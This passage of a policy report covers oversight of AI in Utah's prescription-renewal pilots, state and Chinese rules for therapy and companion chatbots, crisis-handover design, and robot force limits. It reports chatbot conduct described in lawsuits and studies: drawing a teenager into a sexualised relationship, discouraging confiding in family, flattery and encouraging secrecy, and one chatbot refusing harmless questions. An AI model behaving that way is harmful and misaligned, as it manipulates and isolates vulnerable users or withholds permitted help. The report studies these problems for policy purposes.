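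These rules would give the man with the blood-pressure tablets two chances to avoid the dangerous combination. The pharmacy record may show the second doctor's drug, and the software asks him what else he takes. Both checks could miss the drug if he got it as a sample and forgot to mention it. A doctor reading his answers afterwards would see the same incomplete list.

### Withdrawing the doctor

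Under the signed agreement, doctors' oversight of Doctronic decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after the software has issued it. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Published accounts differ on the size of the first phase. Dinsmore writes that doctors must check 250 renewals in each drug class, while Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives a total of 250 patients. The contract originally set an overall total, but the state later changed it so that each group of medicines moves to the second phase separately, after 250 renewals in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the contract, doctors will have to approve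 at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list leaves the first phase.

The change is an improvement, because success with heartburn tablets is weak evidence of success with blood thinners. The state also now counts renewals instead of patients, which matters because one person who takes three drugs can account for three of the 250 renewals.

Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its software writes first prescriptions. Adults photograph their faces and answer questions, and the software chooses from a fixed set of topical treatments. It must refuse or hand over patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or are breastfeeding. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that prices start at $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages, which end by October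 2027.

| Pilot and stage | What doctors review | Patients by the end of the stage | Highest error rate still plausible after no serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, phase 1 (original terms) | Every renewal, before it takes effect | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, phase 2 | Every renewal, afterwards | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Doctronic, phase 3 | 5–10% each month | No limit | Depends on the sample |
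| Nolla, stage 1 | Every prescription, before it takes effect | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, stage 2 | Every prescription, daily, afterwards | 600 | 0.5% |
| Nolla, stage 3 | A weekly sample | No limit | Depends on the sample |

The last column uses the same 3/*n* rule as for crashes, counting each patient as one case. After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Nolla's first hundred patients can rule out only rates above about 3 percent. That may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be a poor basis for renewing blood thinners. A company would need 30,000 cases without a serious error to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

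The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *d* of errors, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). For example, if reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, an error rate of 2 percent is still possible after 250 cases in which they found none, and a rate of 5 percent is possible after Nolla's first hundred.

Later sampling adds evidence slowly. If Doctronic issues 2,000 renewals a month and doctors read a tenth of them, a fault that affects one renewal in a hundred has an 87 percent chance of appearing in the first month's sample, but a fault that affects one in a thousand has only an 18 percent chance. On average, the software would issue about ten faulty renewals before a reviewer saw one.

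The state can require a certain rate of agreement between doctors and the software, as well as a certain number of cases. For pilots like Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a minimum of 95 percent agreement, with no missed safety exclusions, before a company can stop seeking approval in advance. It also describes two independent doctors reviewing each early prescription, while ASCO describes only one. Doctronic's signed agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

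### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations, while Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives 97 percent.

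Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91 percent of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97 percent of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal.

| Out of 100 requests | Approximate number |
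|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Software passed the case on and the doctor agreed that it should | 19 |
| Software passed the case on and the doctor thought it too cautious | 9 |

The 91 percent figure is the better measure of agreement. The second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so a second opinion could only raise the score. If second doctors had also read the approved renewals and queried 9 percent of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 83 percent of the recommendations. The choice of figure could decide whether a company advances, since Doctronic would pass a 95 percent test only with the higher number.

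The disagreements may not mean that the software was wrong. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. A cautious doctor may ask for a blood test that another considers unnecessary. But this shows only that the software is consistent with ordinary practice, and the board's complaint is partly that ordinary renewals deserve more care.

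Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each renewal using the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask an important question, they could easily miss the same thing. Automation bias could also have made them more willing to agree with it. The eye-disease trial was a harder test because its specialists had better images than the software and no reason to follow its answer.

The state has started an independent review, but no findings have appeared yet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that attacked the system found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made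 harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

None of these results show what happens without a doctor. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare, so a doctor had checked every decision before it reached a patient. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its handovers too cautious. A retuned system would make different decisions from the one the doctors had checked, so the state would need new reviews of borderline cases before it relied on the earlier record.

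### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also argued that each renewal is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, rather than routine paperwork. Without these checks, it said, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

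The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They wrote that the pilot was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also criticised the board members for agreeing on a letter outside a public meeting.

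That reply is a better answer to the demand for an immediate suspension than to the medical objection. If a doctor's approval makes the pilot safe, the pilot's safety offers no reassurance about the later phases, which remove that approval. The state can fairly respond that it will withdraw the doctor only if the results justify it. The board's concern then becomes how much evidence is enough, which the contract originally set at 250 patients.

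Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised a related concern. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems, according to the summary of her commentary in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Reviewing the software's decisions would not reveal the loss of these checks, because every renewal might be correct while a patient's undetected cancer grows. The contract reduces this risk by limiting the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician. The size of the reduction depends on the limit for each drug and on whether a short video call replaces a physical examination.

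Mello also found the pre-launch evidence thin. Doctronic's application relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care video appointments, in which the software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 percent of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

According to Dinsmore, the American Medical Association has objected that the software lacks a patient's full clinical context and cannot be held accountable as a doctor can. The association wants AI to support doctors, not replace them. Doctors have a professional and financial interest in that position, but the state itself took the concern about context seriously.

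### Access to health records

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the state considered whether Doctronic should have to check patients' medical records. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys are failing or a hospital has told them to stop taking a tablet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

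The office nevertheless decided not to require access to patients' records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. The office argued that ordinary care often works with incomplete information too. Doctors approve queues of requests without studying each patient's results, and pharmacists in Utah can issue an emergency refill without a doctor's authorisation. Requiring access would also exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of adults in Utah by one estimate.

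This comparison is fair, but the office concedes that it is incomplete. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency refill is meant to last only until the patient can reach a doctor, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days more than once.

The office's other main reason is weaker. It said the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the office wrote in its memorandum that kidney tests are relevant for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also relied on doctors approving every renewal, a safeguard the pilot is designed to remove.

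The office proposed much tighter rules for some drugs. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and pass any positive answer to a doctor. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. People on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor after 60 days and then every quarter. These rules require a doctor's involvement where a missed problem could be fatal, and they address the board's concerns more directly than a general promise of oversight.

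### Shortage and cost

Supporters of the pilot argue that many patients cannot get a timely appointment. Doctronic's proposal, part of its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, notes that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of their territory. New patients can wait weeks or months. A $4 renewal at midnight could keep a patient from running out of blood-pressure tablets, and doctors could spend the time saved on sicker patients.

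The company and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take medicines as prescribed. The pilot's easier renewals can help only some of these patients, since many forget their tablets, cannot afford them or stop because of side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription causes about 30 percent of the problem, but he included people who cannot afford the drug.

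Doctronic's founders also expect the price of an AI consultation to fall from a few dollars to pennies, according to Marginal Revolution. If they are right, human review will soon account for most of the cost of a renewal, giving companies a growing incentive to remove it. Companies could also afford to keep a doctor for the riskier drugs and let software handle the rest.

Whether the pilot saves lives depends on who uses it. Even imperfect software may help people who have no doctor and would otherwise stop taking a drug they need, but it may leave people worse off if they use it to skip an annual check-up. To tell these groups apart, the state would have to ask users what they would have done otherwise and follow their health afterwards, because agreement between doctors and the software does not show who benefits.

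### Whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, even if no doctor has read it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for these doctors have not changed. Doctronic's contract is less strict, because in it the state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if the doctor relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient.

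The promise is understandable, because a doctor who never saw a case would be an obvious moral crumple zone. But it leaves the doctor's name on the prescription with little meaning. A patient can still sue, and the company is a more natural target than the doctor, since it chose the software, wrote the handover rules and collected the fee.

Doctronic's terms of service originally disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The state now also requires companies to insure themselves or hold malpractice cover that includes AI. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic says it has such a policy, but Mello points out that courts have not yet decided whether a company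 is responsible for its software's mistakes as a doctor is for a prescription.

### Whether federal law allows it

A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves federal law in force. Two federal requirements could block the arrangement. One requires the FDA's permission to sell many medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses or treats disease. The other allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer them.

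Removing the doctor may affect whether the medical device rules apply. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can examine the basis for its recommendations themselves. Doctronic could try to rely on this exemption while a doctor approves each renewal, but that would be much harder once renewals go straight to the pharmacy, because no professional would be examining the recommendations. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a device too and, if so, whether it had the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

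The rule on prescribers leaves more to the states, since they license doctors. Utah could argue that a licensed doctor orders each renewal by setting the rules the software follows and letting it use their name. A critic would answer that a doctor who has never heard of the patient has not ordered anything for them. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human, whatever officials call it. TechTarget describes an article in which he argues that such systems should have to meet common standards before they practise, much as doctors do.

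A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that the software would have to meet federal requirements and get the state's authorisation. The bill's sponsor evidently thought existing law did not clearly allow AI to prescribe.

For now, the pilots depend on federal restraint. The Associated Press reports that federal law technically bars AI from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. According to Dinsmore, the agency has described the matter as outside its responsibilities. This position is hard to reconcile with its treatment of IDx-DR, which had to pass a trial with preset minimums before it could tell a patient to come back in a year. The FDA could change its position without any new law, and Utah's agreement would not protect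 Doctronic if it did.

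## Chatbots for children and people in distress

In Utah's prescribing pilots, a doctor approves every decision at first and is less involved later, but chatbots were released without that first stage. When someone tells ChatGPT that they want to die, it normally replies without anyone first reading the message or the reply. In October 2025, its maker, OpenAI, estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week.

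No company could have a person approve every reply at that scale, and lawmakers have not asked for it. They have instead reserved therapy for licensed humans, restricted what chatbots may do with children, and told companies how to respond when a user seems to be in crisis.

### The deaths behind the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that its product had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship and had responded badly when he wrote about suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed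 to his death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he had been at risk for years, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help.

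The opposing parties each chose from the same chat logs, but their claims do not contradict each other. If both claims are accurate, the software detected the danger and repeatedly recommended help, but this was not enough.

Lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicides. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair, and suicides that a conversation prevented do not lead to lawsuits. Public authorities, like families, have nevertheless gone to court. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

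### Therapy reserved for humans

Since 1 August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may schedule appointments, handle bills and keep notes, though using it to record or transcribe a session requires the client's written consent. It may also draft treatment plans if the professional reviews and approves them. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

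MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025) quotes a state press release that presents the ban as a way to protect both patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. The second aim is a reason to ask for evidence that the ban helps patients, though it doesn't make the safety concerns false.

Other states have followed, though the laws covered in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) differ in how much they forbid.

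| State | In force from | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | AI programmed to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Mental health services without a professional, except in an approved study |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
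| Maine | July 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Therapy chatbots, and therapeutic conversations between AI and a professional's clients |
| Rhode Island | January 2027 | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts |

Most of these dates come from Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Tennessee's law is the narrowest because it targets a false claim, regardless of the conversation's topic. Such claims are easy to find. For example, CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy.

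Pennsylvania is trying to use an older law against the same conduct. It sued Character.AI's owner in May 2026, alleging that one of the company's characters had posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up licence number. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) explains that the state accuses the company itself of practising medicine without a licence, which lets the state seek a court order without proving that a patient was injured. No court had ruled on the argument when Manatt Health wrote.

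The Illinois ban may not cover a general chatbot that comforts someone at home, because it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy and defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting. In the Daily Herald, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asks whether a company could comply simply by adding a disclaimer to its website.

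The law clearly forbids a psychologist to give clients a chatbot between sessions, even if the psychologist reads every conversation. A company that offers the same people "companionship" without anyone reading the conversations is much more likely to stay within the law. The ban on detecting mental states could also stop the psychologist from using software that raises an alarm when a client writes about suicide, a safeguard that other states require of companion chatbots.

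California nearly joined these states. Its legislature passed SB 903, which would have reserved therapy for licensed professionals, by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains.

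### Disclosure and crisis referrals

Utah regulated mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Its 2025 law requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies may do with users' information, according to DLA Piper (2025). It also gives a company a defence against some claims if it followed a written safety policy that licensed therapists helped to develop. Quartz (2026) points out that complying with Utah's law does not protect a company in Illinois, where the same product may amount to unlicensed therapy.

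New York and California wrote broader laws for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that the California law requires disclosure and a plan for mental health crises, and that chatbots must block sexual content for minors and prompt them to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue.

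SB 243 will also make companies report how many crisis referrals they issue each year. That number is hard to interpret because it leaves out people in crisis whom the software missed. It also includes unnecessary referrals, so a chatbot could raise its total by showing a hotline number to every user who mentioned a bad day.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares twelve such laws and finds that all require a reasonable effort to refer suicidal users to services such as the national 988 lifeline. Georgia and Washington extend this requirement to self-harm linked to eating disorders. The laws also require reminders that the user is talking to a machine. New York requires one every three hours for all users, while Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors.

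Many users already know that a chatbot is software and can still depend on it, so reminding them may not help. People may be less afraid to disclose things about themselves to a computer, as Gale Lucas and colleagues found, so a reminder might even encourage them to confide in the chatbot. Referring someone to a crisis service is more useful, but the person in crisis still has to contact the service.

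### Age limits

Character.AI restricted its own product before any law required it to. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. They could still use other features, such as making stories with the characters. To enforce this, the company estimates ages with its own software and can send users to an outside service for an identity check.

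Lawmakers have argued about how strictly to limit children's use of chatbots. California's AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*. That test would be hard to meet for a chatbot that can say almost anything. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he worried it might amount to a total ban on use by minors.

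A year later, he signed a law that relies on inspection instead. Companies must assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. In August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) described the bill as also requiring age verification and sending the auditor's report to the state's attorney general.

A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 bars companion chatbots from flattering users under 18, encouraging secrecy or claiming to be a real person with emotions. ABC News reports that the law contains a dozen such prohibitions, which take effect on 1 January, and that the attorney general can ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, warned that several terms are broad or undefined.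 For example, it is unclear when praise for a child's homework becomes flattery. Still, the law addresses the likely source of dependence more directly than a reminder every three hours does.

Congress has done less than the states. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. A year later, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. The states have some room to continue because President Trump's order setting out a plan to override burdensome state AI laws exempts child safety, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*.

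An age limit is only as effective as the method used to check age. If a service asks for a birthday, children can enter a false one. Requiring identity documents makes adults give up their privacy in the conversations they most want to keep private. Software that estimates age will mistake some children for adults and some adults for children. Age limits also do nothing for suicidal adults, and the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability leaves the same gap.

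The stronger argument for age limits is about children's relationships with chatbots more than about crises. Restricting only companionship takes much less away from children than restricting chatbots altogether, because they can still use them for schoolwork. Isolated teenagers lose the most, and some of them may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. Companies that cut them off should at least do it gradually and direct them to a person.

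### China's human takeover rule

In December 2025, China proposed the clearest duty to bring a human into the conversation. Article 11 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft *Interim Measures* (2025) on human-like AI required companies to have a person take over the chat whenever a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures do not include the requirement that a human take over. According to City-Yuwa's translation (2026), a company must have its service calm users in extreme emotional states and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is clearly in danger, the company must intervene, for example by providing assistance, and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact. The text does not require a human to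 take any of these steps.

The draft required emergency contacts only from minors and older users, but the final version requires companies to ask all users for their age and for details such as a guardian or emergency contact. This replaces a trained stranger, available immediately, with someone who knows the user. That person may be the best possible help, but may also be asleep or be the reason for the user's distress. A teenager who is afraid of his father has good reason to keep quiet if the chatbot will call his father.

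Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the other protections:

- Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to provide other human-like services to children under 14.
- Minors must use a special mode with time limits, and their parents can receive safety alerts and block characters.
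- Older users must receive clear warnings, guidance on healthy use and prompt answers to requests for help.
- Everyone gets a reminder after each two hours of continuous use.

The draft would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, such as a simulation of a widow's husband. The final text omits this ban.

If a violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), much less than a night shift of counsellors costs. The power to order a company to stop the service is a stronger incentive. The measures also exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction, although a person in crisis may well be talking to one. Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the measures for classifying vulnerable people by a single standard and propose taking users' mental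 state into account.

### How a handover works and fails

A handover has four steps. Software looks for danger in a message or the whole conversation, then gives it a score. If the score passes a threshold the company has chosen, the system interrupts by changing its reply, showing a hotline number or stopping the chat. Then someone has to take over: a company counsellor, a crisis line, a relative or the emergency services.

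The threshold is a choice between missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and, at the rate OpenAI reported, 1,500 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A sensitive threshold might catch 90 percent of these people and wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else. A strict one might catch 60 percent and wrongly flag 0.1 percent. If a counsellor spends half an hour on each alert, the week looks like this:

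| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger whom the software flags | 1,350 | 900 |
| People in danger whom it misses | 150 | 600 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Counsellors' time | About 5,700 hours | About 950 hours |

The error rates are invented, but the pattern follows from how rare the danger is. Even with the strict threshold, more than half of the alerts are false. If each counsellor works 35 hours a week, the sensitive threshold requires about 160 counsellors and the strict one 27. For ChatGPT's 800 million users, the same calculation gives roughly 130,000 and 22,000. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to choose the strict threshold, or to show a hotline number and employ no counsellors.

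False alarms also do harm. A person describing a sad film may find the interruption silly, but an unnecessary call to parents or the police can be frightening or dangerous. Users who learn which words trigger an alarm can avoid them, so the software misses more of the people it was built to find.

A company can make human review manageable by narrowing its scope. In September 2025, OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and said that a small team would review signs of acute distress and decide whether to alert a parent. This hands the decision to a person, but only for families that have linked their accounts.

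### Tests of crisis replies

In a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues tested chatbots on the middle of the risk range, where danger is hardest to detect. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of 30 questions about suicide, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions and never directly answered the very high-risk ones, but their responses to the questions in between did not reliably follow the clinicians' ratings. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78 percent of the time, Claude 69 percent and Gemini 20 percent. However, Gemini also refused many harmless questions, such as requests for statistics.

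Specialised apps did no better in another test. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues simulated increasing suicide risk with 29 chatbot agents, many of them marketed for mental health. None met the study's criteria for an adequate response, and almost half failed even relaxed criteria. Some did not give an emergency number that worked in the user's location.

In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, in *Nature Medicine*. The service showed its crisis message inconsistently, and more often when an invented patient mentioned no specific method of suicide than when the patient did. A detailed plan usually indicates greater danger, so the service was sometimes less likely to show the message to patients at higher risk.

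Companies replace their models faster than researchers can publish, so none of these scores applies to the chatbots of December 2026. OpenAI said that an October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies in its own difficult self-harm tests from 77 to 91 percent. Short tests can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations like those described in the families' lawsuits. To get useful evidence, regulators should therefore require tests of whole conversations for each new model.

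### The Therabot trial

The best evidence for therapy by chatbot comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College. They built a chatbot, Therabot, and trained it on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. They then recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

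After four weeks, depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points among those with Therabot and by 2.6 among those waiting, on a scale from 0 to 27. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot. The differences remained four weeks later. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

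The effect is substantial, but the comparison with a waiting list probably exaggerates it. The participants knew whether they were getting treatment and reported their own symptoms, so hope and attention could explain part of the improvement. The trial also excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, for whom a bad reply could do the most harm.

Staff also supervised Therabot, reading its messages after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate Therabot messages, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users. At that rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would need some 26,000 interventions over the same period. The trial therefore supports using a chatbot when people review its messages afterwards and respond quickly, but it does not show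 what would happen if a company sold Therabot without those people.

### Where there is no therapist

The main objection to a ban is that many people have no therapist to go to. Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored California's vetoed bill, accepted this. His office's press release, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, states that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. A chatbot costs little and is available at any hour. The Therabot trial compared its chatbot with a waiting list, which is the right comparison for people who would otherwise get no help.

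Supporters of a ban can reply that a shortage of therapists makes a chatbot's mistakes more dangerous, because a person without a therapist has no weekly session in which someone might notice that the chatbot is making things worse. They can add that a cheap substitute gives insurers and governments a reason to stop paying for human therapists. Colorado anticipated this by forbidding insurers to pay for psychotherapy that AI performs, according to Manatt Health.

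If a ban on therapy chatbots leaves general chatbots legal, it raises a problem for both sides. People can still turn to a general chatbot, which weakens the objection that the ban leaves them with nothing. But the ban also doesn't protect them from unsupervised AI. They would be using chatbots that weren't designed for therapy instead of products that were, and that somebody might have tested.

The reply about mistakes is a good argument against unsupervised therapy products until trials show that they are safe, but a poor one against supervised products. A therapist who can see 25 patients a week might follow many more by reading the conversations that software flags, and areas with too few therapists would benefit most. Illinois forbids that arrangement. The ban on posing as a licensed professional is much easier to defend, because falsely believing they have a therapist doesn't help people.

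### Between a ban and free use

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about mental health chatbots on 6 November 2025, when it had not yet authorised any mental health device that used generative AI. The advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with depression, and then versions sold without a prescription or used to treat children. They wanted evidence from properly controlled trials, a plan for users who become suicidal, and monitoring after the product goes on sale. They were more cautious about versions that involved no clinician or were meant for children.

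This resembles how driverless cars get permits, with operating limits that widen as evidence accumulates. But it applies only to products whose makers claim they treat an illness. A company can avoid the FDA by calling its chatbot a wellness or companionship app, and can try to avoid the Illinois ban the same way. Meeting the FDA's requirements also costs money that less cautious competitors don't have to spend. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that relied mostly on scripted replies, closed in June 2025, and its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting those requirements.

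Vermont's ban exempts mental health services that form part of a study approved by an ethics or privacy board (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Professionals may also use AI tools that protect patients' privacy if they first review and approve the services. Under the study exception, a company could test a chatbot on Vermonters who are waiting for a therapist, with staff reading the conversations as they did for Therabot. A second stage could compare reading every conversation with reading only the flagged ones, and count what the flags missed.

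## Robots that touch people: homes, care and surgery

A chatbot can hurt someone only through what they read or hear, but a robot running the same software can also trap a hand, knock over a child or cut the wrong duct in surgery. Staff who review the robot's logs afterwards cannot undo these injuries. Stopping a robot is also harder than ending a chatbot conversation, which a company can do at any moment, because the robot may be holding a patient halfway between a bed and a chair.

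### How hard a robot may push

Nobody can approve every movement of a robot arm, so engineers set limits in advance on how fast it can move, how close it can come to people and how much force it can apply on contact. The most detailed limits are in ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025.

Under one method in the standard, sensors track people, and a moving robot slows or stops before anyone can touch it. Suppose an arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. In that time, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres, and an arm approaching at 1 metre per second covers about 30 more. The two must stay at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the 2025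 edition made the distance formulas binding. In a narrow kitchen, a robot that followed them would stand still much of the time, and it could never touch someone to help them out of a chair.

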